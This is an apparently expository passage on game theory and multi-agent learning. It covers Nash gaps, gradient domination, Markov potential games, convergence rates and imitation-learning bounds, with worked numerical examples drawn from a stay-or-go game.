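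One algorithm treats the last few rounds of play as the state, which turns the repeated game into a stochastic game. It requires opponents to have limited memory and to change their strategies slowly. The average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ once the number of rounds $T$ exceeds roughly $\Delta_T/\varepsilon^4$, where $\Delta_T$ is the total change over time in the opponents' strategies and in the benchmark strategy. If the opponents drift at a constant rate $\delta$, then $\Delta_T$ is at least $\delta T$, and playing longer can't lower the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ below about $\delta^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a drift of 0.0001 per round would keep the bound on average regret at or above about 0.1 per round.

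### Whether an exact equilibrium is nearby

Policies close to an exact equilibrium have a small Nash gap. The converse can fail badly, as in this variant of the prisoner's dilemma, where each cell gives player 1's reward and then player 2's:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0.91 |
| Player 1 defects | 0.91, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Defecting always gives a player 0.01 more reward, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Mutual cooperation has a Nash gap of only 0.01, yet both players are at a distance of 1 from their equilibrium policies, and their rewards are 90 times as high as at the equilibrium. If we shrink the advantage of defecting towards zero, the gap at mutual cooperation shrinks with it, but the distance stays at 1. So no bound on the distance that depends only on the gap can hold for all games.

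Within a single finite game, a small enough gap guarantees that an equilibrium is near. The gap is a continuous function of the joint policy, by the value bounds. The joint policies at least $r$ away from every equilibrium form a closed and bounded set on which the gap is never zero, so the gap has a positive minimum on that set. Any joint policy with a gap below that minimum is within $r$ of an equilibrium. But the minimum depends on the game and may be extremely small.

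It need not be proportional to $r$ either. Suppose two players each choose Safe or Risky, and both receive 0 if both choose Risky and 1 otherwise. If they choose Risky with probabilities $x$ and $y$, each can gain $xy$ by switching to Safe. A joint policy is an equilibrium exactly when at least one player never chooses Risky. With $x=y=0.01$, the gap is 0.0001, but to reach an equilibrium one player would have to lower their probability of choosing Risky by 0.01.

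In two-player zero-sum games, the distance to the nearest equilibrium is at most proportional to the gap. *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* (Song, Lee and Yang, 2023) builds on an earlier result for matrix games. For each state $s$, it uses the matrix game whose payoffs are the current reward plus the discounted equilibrium value of the next state. In this matrix game, the sum of the two players' deviation gains is at least $c_+$ times the Euclidean distance from their action probabilities in $s$ to the nearest equilibrium, where $c_+>0$ is a constant that depends on the game.

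To apply this to the stochastic game, note that a player who best-responds to the other's current policy gets at least the equilibrium value from every next state. Each player's best-response value from $s$ is therefore at least as high as in the matrix game. In a zero-sum game, the players' current values cancel when we add up their gains, so the sum of the gains is at least as large too. If no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ from any state, it follows that

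$$\mathrm{dist}(\pi(s),\text{equilibria in }s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{c_+}\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

Song and colleagues use the constant to prove that their learning algorithm eventually approaches the set of equilibria at a geometric rate. *Breaking $1/\epsilon$ Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes the same asymmetry for games in which the players choose quantum states: the distance to equilibrium always bounds the gap, but bounding the distance by the gap requires an additional result of this kind.

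The constant $c_+$ can be arbitrarily small. For example, if player 1 chooses between rewards of 0.5 and 0.499 and player 2 has no choice, always taking the lower reward gives a gap of only 0.001 at the largest possible distance from equilibrium. A small gap therefore gives a useful bound on the distance only if we also have a lower bound on $c_+$. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, if the Nash gap is at most $\varepsilon$, each player's current value is within $\varepsilon$ of its equilibrium value, no matter how far away the equilibrium policies are.

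## When a gradient test rules out larger deviations

Many learning algorithms improve a policy by following its gradient, the rate at which a player's value changes as the action probabilities change. They stop when no small change helps, but a larger change might still help. In the variant of the stay-or-go game where player 1 controls both states, staying and keeping is a local Nash equilibrium, yet player 1 could gain 4 by changing both choices. This is possible because current play never visits one of the states. If play visits every state, a player who can't gain from a small change can't gain from any change.

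### The policy gradient

Let the parameters of player $i$'s policy be the action probabilities themselves, one number for each state and action. This is direct parameterisation. Write $\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)=V_i^\pi(s)+\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i)$ for the expected total from taking an action once and then following the current policy. If the player changes its probabilities slightly in state $s$, the performance difference lemma gives the change in value: each change in probability times $\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$, summed over actions, times the new policy's share of time in $s$, divided by $1-\gamma$. As the change shrinks, that share approaches the current one, $d(s)$. The gradient is therefore

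$$\frac{\partial V_i^\pi(\mu)}{\partial \pi_i(a_i\mid s)}=\frac{d(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

A joint policy is first-order stationary if no player's gradient points uphill towards any other policy. Let $G_i(\pi)$ be the best first-order improvement, the most that player $i$ would gain by switching to another policy if the value kept changing at its initial rate all the way there. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the $V_i^\pi(s)$ part of $\bar Q_i^\pi$ cancels and

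$$G_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\max_{a_i}\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

This is the maximum of the surrogate from the trust region bounds. It is never negative, and it is zero for every player exactly when the joint policy is stationary.

### Gradient domination

Let $d'$ be the visitation distribution after player $i$ switches to a best response. The mismatch coefficient is the largest ratio $M=\max_s d'(s)/d(s)$. Both *Gradient play in stochastic games* and Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend a single-agent result to show that

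$$g_i(\pi;\mu)\le M\,G_i(\pi).$$

The proof starts from the intermediate bound given by the performance difference lemma, which says that the gain is at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d'(s)\max_{a_i}\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i)$. We write $d'(s)$ as $d(s)$ times the ratio $d'(s)/d(s)$ and replace every ratio by the largest one. This can only raise the total, because the best advantage in a state is never negative.

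States where player $i$ has no action with a positive advantage contribute nothing to the sum, so we can leave them out when computing $M$. In the original game at $q=1$ with player 1 always staying, only $s_0$ remains. Current play is always in $s_0$, and the best response is there 0.1 of the time, so $M=0.1$. Since $G_1=40$, the bound is 4, which equals the exact gain.

It follows that a first-order stationary joint policy is a Nash equilibrium whenever current play visits every state. Play visits every state if the starting distribution $\mu$ gives each state some probability, since $d(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium is first-order stationary, even if play doesn't visit every state. At an equilibrium, a player can't raise their value by moving a small fraction $t$ of the way towards another policy. Dividing the change in value by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to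 zero shows that the slope in that direction isn't positive.

An exact equilibrium found this way also holds from every starting state. If $G_i=0$ and every $d(s)$ is positive, no action has a positive advantage in any state, so player $i$ has no profitable deviation from any state, by the one-shot deviation principle. When $G_i$ is small but positive, an advantage in state $s$ can still be as large as $(1-\gamma)G_i/d(s)$.

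### Why the value need not be concave

For a concave function, the tangent at any point lies above the function, so the gain from any move is at most the first-order estimate. With the other players' policies fixed, a player's value is linear in the player's occupancy measure, though it isn't concave in the policy. The occupancy measure $\lambda(s,a_i)=d(s)\,\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ is the discounted share of time in which play is in $s$ and the player takes $a_i$, and the value is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum\lambda(s,a_i)\,\bar r_i(s,a_i)$.

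Any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable by a stationary policy. So the player can move in a straight line from the current occupancy measure to that of a best response $\pi_i'$, and the value rises at a constant rate the whole way. At a fraction $t$ along this line, the policy is

$$\pi_i^t(a_i\mid s)=\frac{(1-t)\,d(s)\,\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+t\,d'(s)\,\pi_i'(a_i\mid s)}{(1-t)\,d(s)+t\,d'(s)}.$$

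The player's policy at first moves towards $\pi_i'$ in state $s$ at speed $d'(s)/d(s)$. If that speed is finite in every state, the player's value starts rising immediately and never dips on the way to the best response. The mismatch coefficient is the largest of these speeds over all states.

If $d(s)=0$ in a state that the best response visits, the speed is infinite. In the two-state variant, when player 1 stays and keeps, all the time spent in $s_1$ along this line comes from the best response. The policy therefore jumps from Keep to Share as soon as $t$ exceeds zero, and a gradient can't detect an improvement that begins with such a jump.

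### States that play rarely visits

The two-state variant is an example of this failure. Player 1 earns 0.5 a round by staying and would choose Keep in $s_1$. If play starts in $s_0$, it visits only that state, where no action has a positive advantage, so $G_1=0$ and the gradient test passes.

Now let play start in $s_1$ with probability 0.01. Current play spends 0.01 of its time there, and Share has an advantage of 1, so $G_1=10\times0.01\times1=0.1$. The best response spends 0.901 of its time in $s_1$, which makes the mismatch coefficient 90.1 and the bound about 9. The true gain is only 4.06, and the entire difference comes from the loss from going, which the bound counts as zero.

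| Probability of starting in $s_1$ | First-order improvement | Mismatch coefficient | Bound | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.1 | 9.01 | 4.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 900.1 | 9.001 | 4.006 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | none | 4 |

A small gradient therefore doesn't rule out a large gain from deviating unless the mismatch coefficient is also bounded. That coefficient depends on the best response, and anyone who has computed the best response can calculate the gain directly. The simplest way to bound $M$ without the best response is to note that $d'(s)$ is at most 1, so $M$ is at most 1 divided by the smallest $d(s)$. Here the resulting bound on the gain is $100\times0.1=10$, the largest possible value in this game. This bound is never better than the one-step test, which also gives 10 here.

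Gradient domination is also useful because the first-order improvement is an average over current play, unlike the largest advantage over all states. One can therefore estimate the improvement by playing the game, and learning algorithms often drive it towards zero.

One remedy for rare states is to run the test from a different starting distribution. Leonardos and colleagues' inequality still bounds the gain from $\mu$ when the gradient is measured from another distribution, using a ratio that compares visits under the two. If play starts in $s_0$ or $s_1$ with equal probability, the first-order improvement is 5, so the test no longer passes. The ratio for a deviation starting from $s_0$ is $0.9/0.5=1.8$, so the bound is $1.8\times 5=9$. Changing the starting distribution requires a simulator or some other way to start play in any state. Someone working from recorded play is limited to the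 states that the data cover.

### Policies with shared parameters

The argument also depends on direct parameterisation, where the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. A neural network computes the action probabilities in all states from the same parameters, so changing the policy in one state generally changes it in others. The network may therefore be unable to change the policy in a direction that would increase the player's payoff.

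A policy with one parameter shows the problem. Suppose player 1 in the two-state variant must use the same probability $z$ for going in $s_0$ and for sharing in $s_1$, and currently has $z=0$. Starting from $s_0$, raising $z$ changes the value by

$$\frac{z(9z-5)}{0.1+0.9z},$$

which has a slope of $-50$ at $z=0$. Starting from $s_1$, the slope is 10. If play starts in $s_1$ with probability 0.01, the overall slope is $-49.4$, so the policy is stationary. Play visits both states, and the best response is available at $z=1$, where the player would gain 4.06. Gradient ascent would still leave $z$ at zero.

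*Gradient play in stochastic games* cites a similar negative result for general continuous games, where stationary points, and even local maxima, need not be Nash equilibria. The paper leaves nonlinear parameterisations of stochastic games to future work.

Some update rules have spurious fixed points even with a separate probability for each state and action. In the natural policy gradient method that Alatur and colleagues analyze, each player multiplies an action's probability by $\exp(\eta\,\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i))$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An action with probability zero stays at zero, so every deterministic joint policy is a fixed point. If player 1 always stays and player 2 always shares, Go keeps probability zero, although player 1 would gain 4 by going. The method therefore has to start with a positive probability for every action.

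### Whether gradient play reaches a stationary point

In gradient play, all players take gradient steps at the same time, each on its own value, and project the result onto valid probabilities. Nothing guarantees that the process settles down. Take matching pennies, repeated forever, and let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of Heads exceed 1/2. The player who wants to match moves $u$ to $u+cv$, and the other moves $v$ to $v-cu$, where $c$ is proportional to the step size. The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

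$$(u+cv)^2+(v-cu)^2=(1+c^2)(u^2+v^2).$$

So each update moves the players further from the only stationary point until the limits on the probabilities stop the distance from growing, and the players keep circling. *Gradient play in stochastic games* explains that this difficulty arises because the players' gradients need not be the gradient of any single function.

In general games, the convergence guarantees are local. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient updates starting near an equilibrium that satisfies a second-order stability condition converge to it with high probability, even when players estimate their gradients from single episodes. With a suitable step size, the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes. For deterministic equilibria,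 a small change to the projection step generically gives convergence in finitely many episodes.

For exact gradients, *Gradient play in stochastic games* gives an explicit radius around a strict equilibrium. In total variation, it is

$$\frac{\Delta\,(1-\gamma)^3}{16\,n\,S\sum_i A_i}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states and $A_i$ is the number of player $i$'s actions. $\Delta$ is the smallest value, across all states and players, of the margin between the best and second-best action multiplied by $d(s)/(1-\gamma)$. If play in the original stay-or-go game starts in $s_1$ with probability 0.01, Stay with Keep is a strict equilibrium with $\Delta=0.1$. The guaranteed radius is 0.0000004, but gradient play reaches this equilibrium from every starting point, because Keep is always better for player 2, and once player 2 plays Keep, Stay is always better for player 1.

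### Markov potential games

The main exception to this gloomy picture is the Markov potential game, where one function $\Phi$ tracks every player's gain from deviating alone, from every starting state:

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(s)-\Phi^{\pi}(s).$$

Player $i$'s gradient is then the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to player $i$'s own probabilities. When all players follow their own gradients simultaneously, they perform gradient ascent on $\Phi$, even if none of them knows $\Phi$. No such function exists for matching pennies.

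The simplest potential games are those in which all players have the same reward, and the potential is their common value. If the players' actions don't affect the transitions, a stochastic game is a potential game whenever the rewards in each state form one. If actions do affect the transitions, it may not be. Leonardos and colleagues give a two-state example in which each player receives a fixed reward in its preferred state, whatever anyone does. The game changes state when the players' actions differ, so one player wants to match the other's action and the other wants to mismatch. The game therefore has no deterministic equilibrium, and since every Markov potential game has one, it can't be a Markov potential game. They also construct a potential game containing a state where the players' immediate interests are opposed. The next state swaps the two players' rewards, so both receive the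 same total over the two rounds.

In a game with a potential $\Phi$, if players change strategies one at a time and end where they started, the movers' gains must add up to zero because $\Phi$ returns to its original value. A loop whose gains don't add up to zero therefore rules out a potential. *Gradient play in stochastic games* uses such a loop to show that a prisoner's dilemma whose state records past cooperation isn't a Markov potential game, although the one-shot version is a potential game.

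The stay-or-go game fails the same check. Begin with Stay and Keep, starting from $s_0$:

- Player 2 switches to Share and gains 0.
- Player 1 switches to Go and gains 4.
- Player 2 switches back to Keep and gains 9.
- Player 1 switches back to Stay and gains 5.

The players have gained 18 in total and are back where they began, so no potential function exists.

### Rates of convergence

In a potential game, the convergence proof combines gradient domination with a limit on how quickly the gradient of $\Phi$ can change. If the step size is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/(2\sum_i A_i)$, each update raises $\Phi$ by at least the squared Euclidean distance moved, divided by twice the step size, so the moves must eventually become small, as in projected Q-ascent. A small move means a small first-order improvement at the new policy, and multiplying by the mismatch coefficient turns this into a bound on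 the Nash gap. *Gradient play in stochastic games* concludes that the average squared gap is at most $\varepsilon^2$ after

$$\frac{64\,M_*^2\,(\Phi_{\max}-\Phi_{\min})\,S\sum_i A_i}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

iterations, where $M_*$ is the largest mismatch coefficient between any two joint policies.

The number of iterations can be very large. Consider a version of the stay-or-go game with the same transitions, where play starts in $s_1$ with probability 0.01 and both players always receive equal rewards. With two actions per player, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula allows for about four trillion iterations.

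For players with identical rewards, the published guarantees compare as follows, leaving out constants:

| Method and source | Iterations for a gap of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient play, *Gradient play in stochastic games* | $M_*^2\,S\sum_i A_i\,/\,((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Gradient play, Leonardos and colleagues | $D^2\,S\,n\,A_{\max}\,/\,((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Projected Q-ascent, Alatur and colleagues | $\tilde\kappa\sum_i A_i\,/\,((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ |
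| Natural policy gradient, Alatur and colleagues | $\tilde\kappa\,\sqrt n\,/\,((1-\gamma)^4c\,\varepsilon^2)$ |

$D$ is the largest ratio, over all joint policies and states, of how often the policy visits a state to the probability of starting there. The coefficient $\tilde\kappa$ is the smallest value this maximum can take when any reference distribution may replace the starting probabilities, and it never exceeds the number of states. The constant $c$ is the smallest total probability that any player gives to its best actions in any state during the run. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that it can be very small. Their $\sqrt n$ result also assumes that the fixed points of the update are isolated.

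Projected Q-ascent has a better guarantee for rarely visited states because it leaves the factor $d(s)/(1-\gamma)$ out of the gradient. In the variant where player 1 controls both states, going becomes worthwhile once the probability of Share exceeds 5/9. With a step size of 0.1, Q-ascent passes this threshold in 12 updates. Gradient play takes 112 updates if play starts in $s_1$ with probability 0.01, and 1,112 if that probability is 0.001. If the probability is zero, gradient play never passes the threshold. However, Q-ascent needs the action values in states that play may rarely visit.

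Each of the four guarantees depends either on the sum of the players' action counts or not on the number of actions at all. A central learner choosing joint actions would face the product of those counts. With ten players and five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is about 9.8 million. Without a central learner, though, the players may end up at a poor equilibrium. *Gradient play in stochastic games* reports a coordination game with 13 strict equilibria, in which different starting policies led to different equilibria with different total rewards. The total reward rose throughout each run, and the Nash gap went to zero, though not steadily.

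The guarantees cover an average over iterations, so they show that some joint policy along the way has a small gap, but not that the last one does. Players who must estimate their gradients from play need more data. Leonardos and colleagues and *Gradient play in stochastic games* both obtain sample sizes of order $1/\varepsilon^6$. *Gradient play in stochastic games* also includes an experiment on a three-by-three grid, where 300 updates with 10,000 rounds of play each brought the reported gap close to zero. However, that gap is the largest advantage of any action, which the one-step test divides by $1-\gamma$ to bound the gain from a full deviation.

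### Games that are only nearly potential

Exact potential functions are rare, so *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses approximate ones. In a Markov α-potential game, a player's gain from any deviation differs from the change in $\Phi$ by at most $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest error that any function in a broad class achieves. Every finite stochastic game has such an $\alpha$, because even a constant function gives a finite error. The framework is informative only when $\alpha$ is small compared with the range of values.

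If a joint policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of maximising $\Phi$ from every state, no deviation raises $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon$, so no player gains more than $\alpha+\varepsilon$ by deviating. But $\alpha$ can be large. In the stay-or-go game, the gains along the loop of four changes add up to 18, while the changes in $\Phi$ add up to zero. The four errors therefore add up to 18, so $\alpha$ is at least 4.5, nearly half the range of values.

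Near-team games, where each player's reward differs from a common team reward by at most $\beta$ per round, are more favourable. Guo and colleagues prove that $\alpha\le2\beta/(1-\gamma)^2$ for these games. A direct argument that uses the team's value as the potential gives a smaller bound. The error is then the change in a discounted sum of terms between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, so $\alpha$ is at most $2\beta/(1-\gamma)$. For $\beta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the first bound is 2 and the second is 0.2, so a joint policy that maximises the team's value is a 0.2-Nash equilibrium. In congestion games, where players share resources such as roads, Guo and colleagues' bound on $\alpha$ falls as the number of players grows, because each player then has less influence on the transitions.

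Learning adds a larger error than $\alpha$. When $n$ players run projected Q-ascent, each update might lower $\Phi$ by up to about $n^2\alpha$, so the argument no longer shows that the moves shrink to zero. It only bounds their average squared size. Since the Nash gap is proportional to the size of the move, the bound on the average gap levels off at a multiple of $n\sqrt\alpha$. For two players with two actions each, two states and $\gamma=0.9$, this level is about $16{,}000\sqrt\alpha$, leaving out a constant, which is below the largest possible gain only when $\alpha$ is under about $4\times10^{-7}$.

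An error of $\alpha$ also says nothing about slopes, since two functions can be close everywhere while one of them has steep ripples. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, therefore require the error to be at most $k$ times the Euclidean distance between the old and new policies. This also limits the difference between the gradients. Two policies of one player are never more than $\sqrt{2S}$ apart, so if $\Phi$ is differentiable and its best first-order improvement for player $i$ is $\eta$, gradient domination gives

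$$g_i(\pi;\mu)\le M\big(\eta+k\sqrt{2S}\big).$$

The error now enters linearly. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the players' policies converge during learning to a set where the potential $\Phi$ is no lower than its lowest value among certain approximate equilibria. A policy in that set can still have a large Nash gap, even if its potential is high. If there are finitely many equilibria and a further smoothness condition holds, they prove that the policies converge to the neighbourhood of a single equilibrium.

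### Utilities that are not sums of rewards

Some goals, such as visiting all states evenly or matching an expert's pattern of behaviour, don't take the form of a reward per round. In a convex Markov game, a player's utility is a concave function of its occupancy measure, and ordinary discounted rewards are the linear case. The usual Bellman equation isn't available when the utility is nonlinear.

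*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) shows that gradient domination still holds when a player's utility is concave in the occupancy measure. A concave function lies below its tangent, so the gain from moving to another occupancy measure is at most the slope of the utility times the change in occupancy. This bound is the gain in an ordinary decision problem whose reward for each state and action is that slope, so the earlier inequality applies to it.

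For example, suppose player 1 in the stay-or-go game has the utility $-(w-0.5)^2$, where $w$ is the share of time spent in $s_1$. If player 1 always stays, $w=0$ and the slope is 1, which acts as a reward of 1 for time in $s_1$. Going at once brings $w$ to 0.9, so the bound from this ordinary problem is 0.9. The true gain is 0.25, achieved by going with probability 1/9 each round.

Barakat and colleagues define a wider class, general utility Markov games, in which a player's utility can also depend on the other players' occupancy measures. If play visits every state, the Nash equilibria are again exactly the joint policies that a projected gradient step leaves unchanged. This step is a continuous map from the set of joint policies to itself, so an equilibrium exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. This gives an alternative to Fink's proof for ordinary stochastic games.

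When these games also have a potential function, gradient ascent finds an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. If the gradients are estimated, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples when the players can query a simulator from any state, and $1/\varepsilon^5$ when they learn only from their own play. The theory requires each utility to be jointly concave in all the players' occupancy measures. This excludes objectives such as the product of two players' occupancies, for which the tangent argument can fail.

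## Learned policies that match an equilibrium only in the states seen in the data

If every player's policy is close to an equilibrium policy in every state, the Nash gap is small. Imitation learning can rarely achieve this. It copies the actions in recordings of equilibrium play, and researchers use it when rewards are hard to write down, as in driving. With enough data, the learned policies are close to the recorded ones on average over the states in the recordings, but they can be anything in other states.

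### Copying the play without copying the equilibrium

Let $\pi^E$ be the equilibrium that produced the recordings, usually called the expert, and let $d^E$ be its visitation distribution. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, fits each player's policy to that player's recorded actions. Its error is the average distance from the expert's policy, for the player with the largest such average:

$$\varepsilon=\max_i\sum_s d^E(s)\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s),\pi_i^E(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

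Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, ask what this error implies about the Nash gap and about the value gap, which is the most that any player loses because everyone follows the learned policies instead of the expert's. (They use L1 distances and rewards between −1 and 1, but the two conversions cancel in their upper bounds.)

The cloning error controls the value gap. By the performance difference lemma, with the expert's visits as weights,

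$$V_i^{\pi^E}(\mu)-V_i^{\pi}(\mu)\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_s d^E(s)\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi^E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le\frac{n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Each state's weight is its frequency in the data, so errors in unseen states don't matter as long as every player follows the learned policies.

States missing from the data matter when a player deviates. Suppose the expert in the stay-or-go game is Stay with Keep, and play starts in $s_0$. In the recordings, player 1 always stays and $s_1$ never appears. A learned joint policy of Stay with $q=1$ therefore has zero cloning error and zero value gap, but player 1 can gain 4 by going.

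Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, locate the problem by splitting the gain from a deviation $\pi_i'$ into three parts:

$$\big[V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^E}\big]+\big[V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^E}-V_i^{\pi^E}\big]+\big[V_i^{\pi^E}-V_i^{\pi}\big].$$

The last bracket is the loss in value from imitation, which is small. The middle one is the gain from deviating against the expert, which is never positive at an equilibrium. That leaves the first bracket, which compares the learned opponents with the expert's opponents after player $i$ has deviated, possibly in states that the expert never visits. For player 1's switch to Go, the first bracket is 9, the middle one is −5 and the last is 0.

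In a small game, behavioural cloning copies the recorded action frequencies and, by convention, chooses uniformly in states it has never seen. That gives $q=0.5$ here, which happens to be safe because going is then worth 4.5 and staying is worth 5. If staying earned 0.25 per round instead, it would be worth 2.5, and player 1 could gain 2 by going. No other default would be reliable either. Swapping the names of Share and Keep leaves the recordings unchanged, so whatever probabilities a learner chooses in $s_1$, player 2 shares at least half the time under one of the two namings. Under that naming, if the learned player 1 stays, as in the data, and staying earns 0.25 per round, player 1 can gain at least 2 by going.

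*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) finds that imitators can also earn high rewards while remaining far from equilibrium in mean-field games, which model a very large population of similar players. The paper's bound on the Nash gap grows exponentially with the length of the game for behavioural cloning, but only quadratically for an error measure based on adversarial matching.

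### When exact matching is enough

Some imitation methods match how often the expert visits each state, or each combination of state and joint action, instead of fitting the actions directly. Bergerault and colleagues show that matching the state-action frequencies recovers the equilibrium if the match is exact and the expert visits every state. Both conditions are necessary. When they hold, dividing the frequency of a state and action by the frequency of the state gives the action's probability in that state.

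To show that matching states alone is not enough, they construct a cooperative game with three states, in which each of two players has two actions. The game starts in each state with equal probability. If both players always choose their first action, they visit the states equally often and are at an equilibrium. If player 2 always chooses the second action instead, the visits stay the same, but both players receive the lowest reward every round. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average reward falls from 5/6 to 0. Player 2 can undo this by switching back, so the Nash gap is at least

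$$\frac{5}{6(1-\gamma)},$$

or 8.3 at $\gamma=0.9$, where no gain can exceed 10. Behavioural cloning would avoid this particular mistake, because it compares actions as well as states.

Cloning can also fail because of states that never appear in the data. Bergerault and colleagues adapt a game from Tang and colleagues in which two players always receive the same reward. At the recorded equilibrium, play follows a branch of states where the reward is 0. Player 1 alone can divert play to another branch, where the reward is 1 in every state, but whether play stays there depends on what player 2 does in that branch's first state. Player 2's learned policy differs from the expert's only in that unseen state. The learned policies therefore match the expert's state-action frequencies exactly, yet player 1 can gain $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating, which is 9 at $\gamma=0.9$.

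With the rewards that Bergerault and colleagues use, the diversion yields a one-time gain even against the expert, so the expert isn't quite at equilibrium. Setting the reward in the branch's first state to zero removes that gain and leaves a gain of $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, or 8.1, against the learned policies. The players share rewards, so both would benefit from this deviation. A large Nash gap means that the learned policies are unstable, which is not always bad for the other player.

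### The smallest gap consistent with an error

A lower bound on the gap might show when imitation has certainly failed. For a given game and matching error, Bergerault and colleagues consider all joint policies whose state-action frequencies differ from those of some equilibrium by exactly that error. They prove that computing the smallest Nash gap among these policies is PPAD-hard, even for a two-player game with one state and known payoffs. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is among the hardest of them. Computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists for finding one.

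The proof shows how a fast method for computing the smallest gap could be used to find equilibria. An algorithm would replace the payoffs of one action with a value so low that the player would always avoid it, then use the method to check whether the smallest gap rises. If it does, the action is needed. Repeating this for every action of both players identifies the actions that an approximate equilibrium uses, and a linear program then finds their probabilities.

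This hardness concerns the best case over a whole set of policies. If the game is known, computing the gap of one learned policy requires only a best-response calculation for each player. The result also doesn't rule out useful upper bounds on the gap, which a guarantee requires.

### Bounds that depend on how best responses move

An upper bound is available if the expert's policies are dominant, meaning that each player's policy is a best response to whatever the others do. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in this case

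$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)\le\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Dominance makes the expert's own policy a best response to the learned opponents, so player $i$'s deviation gain is $V_i^{\pi_i^E,\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}$. Adding and subtracting the expert's value $V_i^{\pi^E}$ splits this gain into two differences, each between the expert's joint policy and another one, so the performance difference lemma can weight both by the expert's state visits. In the first difference, only the other $n-1$ players' policies change, which contributes at most $(n-1)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the second, all $n$ change, which contributes at most $n\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The total is $(2n-1)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which the paper rounds up. This is the bound for policies that are close in every state, but with an average distance in place of the largest one.

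With two players and $\gamma=0.9$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a cloning error of at most 0.00025.

For other equilibria, the best response to the learned opponents may differ from the expert's policy. Bergerault and colleagues measure how far it can move with a function $\delta$. The game is $\delta$-continuous at $\pi^E$ if, for every player $i$ and every $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^E}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_{-i},\pi_{-i}^E)\le\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^E}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_i^*,\pi_i^E)\le\delta(\varepsilon)$$

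for every best response $\pi_i^*$ to $\pi_{-i}$. The earlier proof still works if we allow for this movement, and gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)\le\frac{2n\varepsilon+\delta(\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With more than two players, the others' joint policy can be off by $(n-1)\varepsilon$, so the bound should use $\delta((n-1)\varepsilon)$. The definition requires every best response to be close to the expert's policy, which can fail even under dominance if several policies tie for best. The proof needs only one close best response, because all best responses earn the same. If we relax the definition to require only one, dominance corresponds to $\delta=0$.

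The stay-or-go game is outside the dominant case because player 1's best response changes from Stay to Go once $q$ exceeds 5/9. If play starts in $s_0$, the best response can switch completely even when the cloning error is zero. So $\delta$ equals 1 for every positive error, and the general bound is at least 100, which is ten times the largest possible gain.

The dominant-strategy formula still fails when play occasionally visits $s_1$. Suppose play starts in $s_1$ with probability 0.001. Learning $q=1$ then gives a cloning error of 0.001, so the formula would limit the gap to 0.4, but player 1 can gain 3.996. The general bound is useful here if the error is small enough. If the error is below about 0.00055, $q$ stays under 5/9, so no best response changes, $\delta$ is zero and the gap is at most 0.22. Just above this threshold, $\delta$ jumps to 0.999.

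Bergerault and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur at arbitrarily small errors. For any $\varepsilon>0$, they construct a game in which the expert visits every state, so that perfect cloning would recover the equilibrium, but an error of $\varepsilon$ can move a player's best response as far as possible from the expert's policy. A useful $\delta$ therefore has to come from knowledge of the particular game, which imitation learners usually lack.

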